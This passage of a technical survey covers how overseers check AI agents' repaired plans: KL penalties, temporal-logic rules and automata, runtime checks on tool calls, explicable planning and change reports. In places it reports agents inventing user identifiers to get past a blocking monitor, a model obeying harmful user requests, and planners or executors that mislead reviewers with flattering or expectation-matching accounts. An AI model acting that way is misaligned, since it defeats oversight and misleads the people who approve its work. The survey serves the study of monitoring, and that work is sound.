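These results are also the best evidence here for having some penalty. Training without one was disastrous in most of the simulations, while even the ordinary KL penalty kept the policy about as good as the reference or better. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, and choosing that strength requires the true reward, which developers normally lack. Penalizing actions and penalizing states are equivalent for single responses by a language model, but the difference matters more for agents that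 use tools over many steps.

### The penalty in recent training

Some recent systems train without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which trains language models to reason at length about mathematics, drops the penalty as unnecessary because the model has to move far from its starting point to learn this. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. DAPO keeps the clipping but allows larger increases, because the usual setting lets a token with a 1% probability rise only to 1.2% in one update. The trained model scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for the basic method, although the breakdown of this gain doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty. Checking the final answer also doesn't test whether the model has kept other properties an overseer may have approved.

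A policy trained by reinforcement learning can stay close to the original even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left the model's earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while training on example answers damaged them for a similar gain in new skill. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses the model already gives, whereas training on example answers can move it arbitrarily far from those responses.

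They also found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image experiment. In that experiment, training on example labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that staying close to the original model preserves general abilities, which standard tests can measure, but weaker evidence about rare precautions, which a policy can lose with almost no increase in KL divergence.

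Papers from 2026 differ in how they use the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without it, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to its original model, so the policy may lose what it had learned. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) uses the penalty to stabilize early training and then reduces it to zero. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a model for materials science, keeps the penalty to prevent garbled language, changes of format and responses that exploit the reward. But it averages the KL divergence over the response's tokens, so a change that adds 4.6 nats to the total adds only 0.0046 to the average for a response of 1,000 tokens.

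Repeating the approval tests on the new policy can reveal that a rare behaviour has become common, which such an average may not show. A behaviour that occurs once in 20,000 runs will probably not appear in 300 tests of the original policy. If training makes it routine, the same 300 tests will almost certainly reveal it, provided they include the situations where it occurs.

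## Checking a repaired plan against temporal-logic safety rules

Tests of a learned policy can miss something it does once in 20,000 runs. A plan is easier to check because it is a finite list of steps that a program can go through in full. If the overseer writes an approved property as a formal rule, the program can check whether a repair breaks it, even if the repair is very close to the approved plan.

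### Three rules in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which here records the action at each step and the facts that hold after it. Four operators are enough for the server:

- **G p:** p holds at every step from now on.
- **F p:** p holds now or at some later step.
- **p U q:** q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that.
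- **p W q:** the same as U, except that q may never hold, in which case p must hold to the end.

Overseers often want rules that use "never", "always eventually" or "not before". The table gives one rule of each kind. In the formulas, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

| Rule | Formula | Approved plan | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never be without a trusted copy | G(old ∨ verified) | passes | fails | fails | passes |
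| Always eventually detach an attached disk | G(attach → F detach) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Do not delete before verifying | ¬delete W verify | passes | fails | fails | passes |

None of the three repairs passes all three rules. R3 keeps a trusted copy but leaves the extra disk attached. It needs one more step to detach the disk, which raises its action distance from 1 to 2. The approved plan never attached a disk, so the overseer had no reason to consider the rule on detaching disks when reviewing it.

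LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, where G F p means that p keeps happening forever. That suits a robot that patrols indefinitely, but a plan has a last step. In the finite-trace version, G F p only requires p to hold at that step, so a plan with a single backup at the end satisfies "always eventually make a backup". The disk rule avoids this problem by stating what triggers the obligation.

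The choice between U and W also matters, because with U the third rule would require a verification in every plan. An executor that stopped after the copy to ask the overseer for help, and never resumed, would break the rule under U but not under W.

### An automaton for the deletion rule

A program can check the third rule with a small automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state as it reads each action. It starts in the state "waiting".

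| Current state | After verify | After delete | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | cleared | violated | waiting |
| cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The executor has already made the copy, which leaves the automaton in "waiting". From there the repairs run as follows:

- **R1:** the switch leaves it in "waiting", and the deletion moves it to "violated". The later verification changes nothing.
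- **R2:** the switch and the deletion have the same effect as in R1.
- **R3:** attaching the disk leaves it in "waiting", and the verification moves it to "cleared", where it stays during the switch and the deletion.

Like the plain rule about order, this automaton accepts a deletion even if a step has altered the new copy since its verification. The overseer can close this gap by making every action that writes to the new copy send the automaton from "cleared" back to "waiting". If "write" stands for any such action, the stricter rule is

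(¬delete W verify) ∧ G(write → (¬delete W verify)),

where ∧ means "and". A repair that inserts a write between the verification and the deletion now fails.

### Rechecking only what changed

The checker didn't have to read the copy step again for each repair. If u is the executed part of the plan, v is the new remainder and δ*(q, w) is the state that the automaton reaches from q after reading w, then

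δ*(q₀, uv) = δ*(δ*(q₀, u), v).

The automaton's state after u contains everything about the past that matters for the rule. The checker can therefore store that state and run the automaton from there on v alone. This gives the same result as a full check if the rule hasn't changed and the record of u is correct. If the overseer adds a rule halfway through execution, the checker has to run the new rule's automaton over the whole history. If the executor learns that an earlier verification actually failed, the checker has to correct the record and rerun the automaton from that step.

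The checker can also reuse its work on steps after the change. Suppose it stored the automaton's state and the predicted facts after each step of the approved plan. If both match the stored values at some point after the changed part, and the remaining steps are the same, the old result still holds for those steps. In R3, for example, after the executor attaches the disk, the facts match those predicted after copying, and the automaton for the deletion rule is in "waiting", as it was in the approved plan. The old result still holds for the last three steps, so the checker has to examine only one new action.

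The same repair requires a longer check under the disk rule. It puts that rule's automaton in a state that means "a disk is attached", which the automaton never entered in the approved plan. The automaton's runs on the two plans don't match again until some step detaches the disk. R3 has no such step, so the checker has to continue to the end, where it finds the unmet obligation. In a 50-step plan, a change at step 3 can require checking all 47 later steps.

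This reuse saves little time on a plain list of actions, because reading 50 actions takes almost no time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that an automaton monitor needs a constant amount of computation per action. The survey contrasts this with general LTL model checking, which examines every behaviour a model allows. The computation for model checking can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and the verified systems in the survey handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions. Incremental checking is more useful when the plan has many branches or when predicting each state requires a slow simulation.

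### Building the rules into the repair

A validator such as VAL checks only the finished plan. It accepts all three server repairs unless the problem contains further rules. If it rejects R1, the executor still has to find another repair.

PDDL3, a mid-2000s version of the standard planning language, lets the overseer put such rules into the planning problem as trajectory constraints, which restrict the states a plan passes through. The constraint "always (old or verified)" expresses the first server rule. "Sometime-before gone verified" requires *verified* to have been true before *gone* becomes true. A planner that supports these constraints returns only plans that satisfy them.

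One way to provide this support is to turn each automaton into ordinary facts and actions. For the deletion rule, the planner needs a fact "cleared", which verification makes true and deletion requires. For the disk rule, it needs a fact "no disk outstanding". Attaching a disk makes this fact false, detaching the disk makes it true, and the goal includes it. "Not before" rules become preconditions, and "eventually" rules become extra goals.

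The executor can then use Resa to find the closest repair that follows the rules. With only the deletion rule, Resa again finds R3. With the disk rule added, it includes the step that detaches the disk, and the cost rises from 1 to 2. If a planner that searches exhaustively finds nothing, no repair in the model satisfies the rules, and the executor should stop and ask. A validator that rejects one plan after another can't establish that no such repair exists. However, each rule gives the planner more to track. Ten automata with three states each have 59,049 combinations of states, although the planner may reach only a few of them.

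### Revising a robot's route or controller

Robots often have an incomplete map, so their plans fail when they find a wall or a locked door. Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas proposed a method for handling this problem in *Revising motion planning under linear temporal logic specifications in partially known workspaces* (2013). The robot plans a route that satisfies a task written in linear temporal logic (LTL). As it moves, it updates its map with what it observes, and verifies and revises the route.

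Such a planner searches a product of the map and the automaton, in which each node pairs a place with an automaton state. Suppose a hospital robot must pass a disinfection station before it enters a ward. If the robot meets a blocked corridor after disinfection, the planner searches for a new route from the pair "this corridor, disinfected" and can send the robot straight to the ward. From the pair "this corridor, not disinfected", every acceptable route still passes the station. A revision that kept only the robot's position would lose the record of whether it had been disinfected.

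Later methods relax other assumptions. *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (2023) doesn't require the robot to know all the regions that its task mentions. Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, consider tasks such as "first go to region 1, then go to region 2" when the robot has only probabilities for where the regions are. They build this uncertainty into the product automaton, assign a reward to each edge and recalculate the best choices online.

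Some robots work among moving people and doors, so they need a reactive controller, which specifies a response to every possible change in their surroundings, rather than a fixed route. Synthesis, the computation of such a controller from LTL rules, can take a long time. In *Patching task-level robot controllers based on a local μ-calculus formula* (2013), Livingston, Prabhakar and colleagues therefore patch an existing controller. When a passage closes, their method considers only the states around it and computes a local strategy that gets the robot past the blockage and back to the old controller. The patch must also make progress towards the goal, because otherwise the robot could go round in circles while each move looked correct.

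The amount of work a patch can save depends on the size of the neighbourhood. A map of 100 × 100 cells combined with a three-state automaton has 30,000 states, while a neighbourhood of 5 × 5 cells has 75. If the robot can get round the obstacle within those 25 cells, the program can leave the other 29,925 states unchanged. Otherwise, it has to enlarge the neighbourhood or synthesize the whole controller again, and the first attempt is wasted. A successful patch guarantees a correct controller for the new map, but not the smallest possible change.

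Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) addresses tasks that a robot's existing skills can't accomplish. Their method suggests changes to the skills in the formal description, then checks whether the robot can physically perform the changed skills. An overseer should treat this as a larger change than a new route, because it gives the robot abilities the original review didn't cover.

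Guarantees for reactive controllers usually take the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the robot satisfies its rules". *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) deals with cases where those assumptions fail. The original guarantee then no longer applies, even if the robot's controller hasn't changed.

### Checking a language model's plan before execution

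*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people who use a language model to plan ordinary tasks. In one example, a counsellor must bring three family members to a room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 writes a plan and also extracts the rules from the request. It fits each rule to an LTL template, translates the result for a model checker and shows the user a plain-language version to confirm. The model checker lists the rules that the plan breaks, and GPT-4 tries again, for at most three attempts in a round.

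VeriPlan lets the user set how strict each rule is, from a preference to a hard requirement. It then checks only a sample of the rules, and a rule with a low setting is less likely to be included, so it may go unchecked. One participant set "no one travels without me" to 70% as a form of negotiation. A lower setting is reasonable for a preferred meeting time, but the overseer of the server should keep the deletion rule at 100%.

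In a 12-person study, participants rated the full VeriPlan system significantly higher than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how many plans were correct. Ten participants also wanted the system to suggest how to fix a plan or its rules. VeriPlan sends the broken rules back to the model and asks for a new plan, but doesn't limit how much the plan may change.

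### Checking each tool call during execution

Many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check in advance. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call before the agent makes it. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another, and they can refer to the results of earlier calls. For the server, a rule could require the agent to call "verify" and get the result "passed" before it calls "delete". This rule is stricter than the automaton above, which reaches "cleared" even if the check fails.

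Agent-C keeps a trace of the tool calls so far. It adds the proposed call and uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy all the rules. Z3 reuses results from earlier steps. If no compliant continuation exists, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the tool name and continue from there, but with a commercial model it has to resend the whole prompt.

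Under the disk rule, Agent-C would allow the agent to attach the disk, because a later call could detach it. If the agent tried to finish without detaching it, Agent-C would end the session in an error state. But Z3 treats every future call as available, even when the disk will be impossible to detach, so Agent-C can let an agent enter a dead end.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). In the table, "completed" means the agent finished the task without breaking the policy.

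| Model and setting | Followed policy, alone | With Agent-C | Completed, alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures mainly confirm that the program rejects every call that would break an encoded rule, as it was designed to. The gains in completed tasks are small but more informative, because they show that enforcement needn't make an agent less useful. Agent-C made a larger difference when simulated users tried to get the agent to break the rules. In 17 such tests for the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time on its own and never with Agent-C.

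Kamath and colleagues report Agent-C's running time for one open model, Qwen3-32B. The average ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it, an increase of 44%. Despite these figures, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists Agent-C's running time as not quantified.

### Correcting one call or repairing the plan

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions in similar customer service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, the agents made up user identifiers to get past the check.

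Agent-C does report this measure, as its figure for completed tasks, although the survey says it does not. The figure is far higher there. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 42% of the shop tasks with Agent-C. The comparison shows that enforcement does not inevitably push the completion rate below 5%, but it doesn't prove that replacing a call works better than blocking it, because the two experiments used different models and rules.

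Agent-C replaces single calls but doesn't repair a whole segment of a plan. This matters in the server example if an agent intends to carry out R1. Agent-C allows the switch because the agent could still verify the copy before deleting anything. It stops the agent only when the agent tries to delete, and by then users depend on a copy that nobody has checked. If the agent now attaches the disk, verifies the copy, deletes and detaches the disk, its trace satisfies all three rules. An automaton run on all of R1 in advance would have rejected it before the switch, when the executor could still choose R3.

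An executor can check the whole proposed repair before carrying it out, then check each call during execution in case the agent departs from the repair. For the first check, the agent must have written out the repair in full, in terms that the rules can refer to.

### When a passing result is wrong

Translating ordinary language into formal specifications is a weak point. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 96.1% of the planning problems GPT-4o produced on one benchmark had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. In a separate test of translation into LTL, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.1% when people helped resolve ambiguities. These figures come from older models and can't be compared with each other. Kamath and colleagues had a better result with a clear policy document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for the shop, and a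 Qwen3-8B agent followed the policy and completed tasks as often under those rules as under handwritten rules.

A wrong formula can look right. One of VeriPlan's templates for strict order says that the meatballs can't be cooked until the ingredients are mixed, and its formula has the form G(¬cook U mix). For the server, this becomes G(¬delete U verify), which requires "no deletion until a verification" to hold at every step, including the deletion itself. At the deletion step, the verification is in the past, so the formula rejects the approved plan. It would work if "verify" stood for the lasting fact *verified* instead of the action. A user who sees only the ordinary-language version can't see that the formula differs from it.

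Checking the approved plan against every new rule would reveal this mistake. If the plan fails, either the translation is wrong or the overseer overlooked something. The overseer should also try the rule on a plan that ought to fail, such as R1, because the approved plan will also pass a rule that is too weak.

A correct rule can still give a wrong result if the record of the world is wrong. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the data its tools use. If another team's program alters the new copy after the verification, the automaton stays in "cleared" because the executor's record doesn't include that change. The 2023 method for robots in partly unknown workspaces also assumes that the sensors make no errors within their range. The executor can reduce this risk by rechecking important facts just before an irreversible step, for example by comparing the checksums again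 before the deletion.

A checker can enforce only the rules it is given, so without the disk rule, R3 passes even though it leaves a borrowed disk attached to the server. The executor can at least look for actions in the repair that are neither in the approved plan nor mentioned in any rule. It would then find the step that attaches the disk and could ask about it before going ahead.

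## Repairs that overseers can recognize and predict

When an executor asks to attach an extra disk, the person who must answer compares the proposed change with what they expected the executor to do. That expectation may differ from both the approved plan and the repair the executor considers sensible. Robotics researchers have studied such expectations for more than a decade, often by showing people what a robot does and asking how they interpret it.

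### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Suppose someone is watching a robot clear a table where a glass and a jug stand side by side. The robot's behaviour is explicable if it is what the observer expects of such a robot. For example, the observer would expect it to carry the glass to the sink rather than sweep it off the table into a bin, even if sweeping takes less effort. Behaviour is legible if the observer can infer the goal early, for instance by seeing from the first part of the arm's movement that the robot is reaching for the glass. It is predictable if an observer who already knows that the robot is reaching for the glass can foresee how the arm will move.

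*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies the distinction to whole plans. A plan is explicable if it matches one of the plans the observer expects, while a predictable plan also narrows down how the robot could continue. For example, the observer may find it equally sensible to clear the glasses first or the plates first. A robot that takes one glass and then one plate may be following a sensible plan, but the observer can't tell what comes next.

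Legibility and predictability can conflict, as Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa found in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). In the model that Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) set out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, the observer expects the arm to take an efficient path, such as the shortest one. A path with cost C has a predictability score of exp(−C). To guess the goal, the observer considers how well the movement so far would fit an efficient path to each object. In a simplified version, with both objects equally likely at the start,

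P(goal | movement so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost),

where the extra cost is how much this movement adds to the cheapest path to that goal.

Suppose the glass and the jug are 20 cm apart, each is 51 cm from the robot's hand, and every 10 cm of movement adds a penalty of 1. After the hand has moved 20 cm straight towards the glass, the observer assigns only a 56% probability that it is reaching for the glass, because a path to the jug could have started in almost the same way. If the hand first swings out at 45 degrees, away from the jug, the probability after 20 cm is 67%. But the whole path is now 5 cm longer, which lowers its predictability score to 60% of the direct path's.

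Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments with a simulated point, a two-armed robot and a human showed the same conflict in practice. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerating the motion more made the goal clearer only up to a limit. Beyond that, people became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing.

The server repairs differ in a similar way. After the copy, R1 and R2 both begin by switching the traffic. Someone watching this step can't tell which of the two the executor has chosen, or whether it will attach the disk and verify the copy before deleting anything. They find out only when the deletion happens, which is too late to object. R3 begins with a step nobody predicted, but the verification right after it shows what the disk is for.

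### Planning to match what people expect

An observer has a model of the robot, which consists of beliefs about what it can do and how much each action costs. This model may differ from the robot's own. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have the planner minimize

cost(π) + α·dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan the observer expects and α sets how much the robot will pay to look familiar. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 6 and is at distance 4 from the expected plan, which costs 9. The robot then follows the expected plan if α is above 0.75.

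The planner can't inspect the observer's model, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance from people's reactions. People watch a plan one action at a time and label each action with the task it seems to serve, if any. When a rover drives one way and then straight back for no apparent reason, for example, the return trip gets no label. The explicability score is the share of actions with a label, and a statistical model trained on these labels predicts them for new plans.

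Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavier and took more effort to lift, but people could not tell which. The statistical model was trained on labelled plans for 23 problems, and 13 people then labelled videos of the robot solving eight new ones. They could assign a task to 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the plans that took the least effort. They also rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, compared with 6.92 for the least-effort plans. The test included only problems where a plan was likely to look odd, so the usual difference is probably smaller.

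Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, specify the observer's model in full. For a simulated self-driving car, they based the model on a questionnaire. For example, all 20 participants wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The participants also marked each action in a set of 40 plans as explicable or not. A program then learned to predict a plan's explicability score from its distance to the nearest expected plan, measured by comparing the two plans' actions, causal links and visited states.

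Ten people then scored new plans for 13 driving problems, and the explicable plans scored higher than the lowest-cost plans on every problem. In seven of these problems, the explicable plan had a higher cost. In a second test, a delivery robot following the lowest-cost plans carried a drink and electronic devices on the same tray. Nine people gave higher scores to plans that delivered them separately, although this took extra trips.

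These experiments support the idea that distance from an expected plan affects how people judge behaviour, but the relationship isn't simple. A linear formula using the three distances explained 54% of the variation in scores for the car and 31% for the delivery robot. A more flexible model explained 90% and 75%, but it may have fitted its training data too closely, since it had only 159 and 40 examples. The order of actions also matters to people, so a car that signals before changing lanes is explicable, but one that performs the same actions in reverse order is not.

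Both explicability scores have a serious weakness as tests of a repair. They are shares of actions, so a single alarming action barely lowers the score of a long plan. A 50-step plan that deletes the only trusted copy could still score 98%. R1 might score 100%, because an observer can see how each of its actions contributes to a migration.

A planner that seeks high scores could also learn to exploit what people overlook. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that an agent could deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if reviewers tend to miss a certain kind of loss, repairs with that loss will score well.

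### The expected repair and the closest repair

The plan an overseer expects after a disruption may differ from the approved plan. Suppose a hospital robot's approved plan uses the east lift, which breaks down. Waiting for an engineer adds one action and keeps all the others, so the action distance is 1. Taking the west lift removes one action and adds another, so the distance is 2. Anyone who knows the building will expect the robot to take the west lift, so waiting would be more surprising even though it is closer to the approved plan.

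People's expectations also depend on what they know about the failure. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) assumes that observers revise their expectations as they watch the robot act. An overseer who believes the server still has scratch space expects the executor to verify the copy next. All three repairs begin with a different step, so each will look like a mistake. The executor should therefore report the failure before it presents a repair.

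### Explaining the difference

In the tower experiment, the robot could have told people which block was heavy. Its optimal plan would then have made sense to them without any changes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). The agent looks for changes to the person's model that would make its plan the best one in that model, and presents those changes as the explanation.

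Programs usually look for the fewest changes, so that the person has little to take in. Several explanations may be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some more than others, even when the explanations are equivalent in theory.

Suppose the overseer believes that the copy left enough scratch space and that deletion requires a verified copy. R3 then looks wasteful because the disk seems unnecessary. Telling the overseer that the copy used up the scratch space is enough to explain R3, because that single correction makes it the shortest working plan in the overseer's model too.

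Explaining R2 takes a second correction to the overseer's model, that deletion does not require a verified copy. Model reconciliation would include this correction because it is true in the executor's original model, but here the overseer's model is the better one. The method assumes that the executor is right and the overseer needs correcting, which is reasonable for facts the executor has observed, such as a lack of space. If the two models disagree about what a plan must satisfy, the executor should ask the overseer.

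Overseers can also question a repair by adding constraints, an approach that *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) develops. To find out why R3 needs the disk, the overseer forbids using the disk and has the planner try again. With the original actions, the shortest result is R2, which takes two fewer steps but never verifies the copy. Comparing the two plans shows that R3 needs the disk so that it can verify the copy.

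An agent can both explain its plan and make the plan more familiar. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) uses one parameter to set the balance between the two. A Mars rover or a rescue robot in a collapsed building may have little bandwidth, which is a reason to choose behaviour that needs no explanation. The server's executor can easily send a few sentences about the disk, so it doesn't need to choose a worse repair for the sake of familiarity.

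### Limiting the price of looking familiar

Sometimes it is dangerous to do what people expect. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to hand over a box and can put it down at A, close to the person, or at B. The person expects A. There is a cup near A, and if it is full, knocking it over could cause an electric shock. The robot knows whether the cup is full, but the person may not be able to see this.

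Hanni and colleagues have the robot choose the policy with the highest expected reward in the person's model, V_H, subject to a limit in the robot's own model:

V_R(π) ≥ δ·V_R(π*).

Here V_R is the expected reward in the robot's model, π* is the best policy in that model, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The condition has to hold from every state, so it still applies partway through a task.

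Suppose B is always worth 95 to the robot, while A is worth 100 if the cup is empty and 60 if it is full. With δ at 0.9, the robot may use A when the cup is empty. When the cup is full, every permitted choice must be worth at least 85.5 (0.9 × 95), so the robot has to use B. A weighted sum of reward and familiarity doesn't enforce this minimum. If familiarity earned a bonus of 40, A would score 100 even with a full cup, and the robot would choose it.

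The limit works only if unsafe behaviour has a low reward in the robot's model, which Hanni and colleagues state as an assumption. The server model doesn't meet it. If each step lowers the reward, R2 has the highest reward because it is the shortest repair, so it passes the limit for any δ. The overseer would have to add a penalty for having no trusted copy or, more safely, require a trusted copy as a separate rule.

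*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to agents that learn their behaviour, with the aim of keeping the risk low during learning as well.

### Finding the changes that need review

Overseers can't assess a change they haven't noticed, and agents now produce far more activity than anyone can read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as monitors that read an agent's work and pick out decisions the user should verify. In one experiment, the researchers altered five documented behaviours at a time in software projects, in ways the existing tests did not detect. One change made a program score answers by similarity of meaning instead of exact matching, so the program still ran but its results meant something different. R1 passes the plan validator VAL in the same way.

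A second test uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, such as a clean-up that risked deleting saved data. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the test's three measures. They usually did better when a program first grouped each request with the agent's actions and response, and recorded the source of each piece of evidence. Such a monitor can help an overseer decide where to look, but it misses too much to replace a check of the approved properties.

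Sun and colleagues tested AI monitors, so their results don't show how well people review changes. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) studies people revising language-model agents' plans by writing comments or by editing the steps and links directly. Participants rate how easy each method is, how much mental effort it takes and whether the new plan matches their intent. Graders also give each plan one point for every essential step it contains, up to three. R1 would get full marks on a count like this. No study seems to have measured how often people notice that a repaired plan has lost a safeguard.

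### What a change report should contain

The executor could summarize R1 as "All four approved steps remain. Verification now comes last because storage is short." Both sentences are true, and a busy reviewer might well accept them. But they leave out the fact that the executor will delete the old data before checking that the new copy is good.

A more useful report gives the changed steps, the reason for the change and the result of rechecking each approved property. The table shows example reports for R1 and for a version of R3 that detaches the disk at the end.

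| | R1 | R3, with the disk detached |
|---|---|---|
| Changed steps | Verify now comes after switch and delete | Attach the disk before verify; detach it after delete |
| Reason | The copy used up the scratch space, and deletion frees some | The copy used up the scratch space, and the disk provides some |
| A trusted copy always exists | Fails from the deletion until the check | Passes |
| No deletion before verification | Fails | Passes |
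| Detach any attached disk | Passes, since there is no disk | Passes |
| Not covered by any rule | Nothing new | Whether someone else needs the disk |

The list of changes should name the steps whose relative order has changed. "Verify now comes after delete" is much more informative to the overseer than "verify has moved to the end". Changes that affect irreversible actions should come first.

To give the reason for a repair, the executor should state what it expected, what it observed and where the observation came from, such as a timestamped storage reading. It can also describe the best alternative it rejected. For R3, that could be the plan without the disk, along with the safeguard that plan would lose.

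The section on properties has to name each rule, because "No problems found" could mean either that the repair passed every rule or that the executor checked none.

An ordinary program can produce the list of changes and the check results directly from the two plans. A language model may be better at wording the reason for the repair, but if the same model chose the repair, its explanation may be too favourable. Links to the original readings let the overseer check it.

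An overseer can test the format on reviewers before relying on it. After reading a report on R1, the reviewers should be able to say when the old data will disappear and whether a verified copy will exist at that moment. If many of them answer wrongly, the report needs rewriting, even if they found it easy to read.
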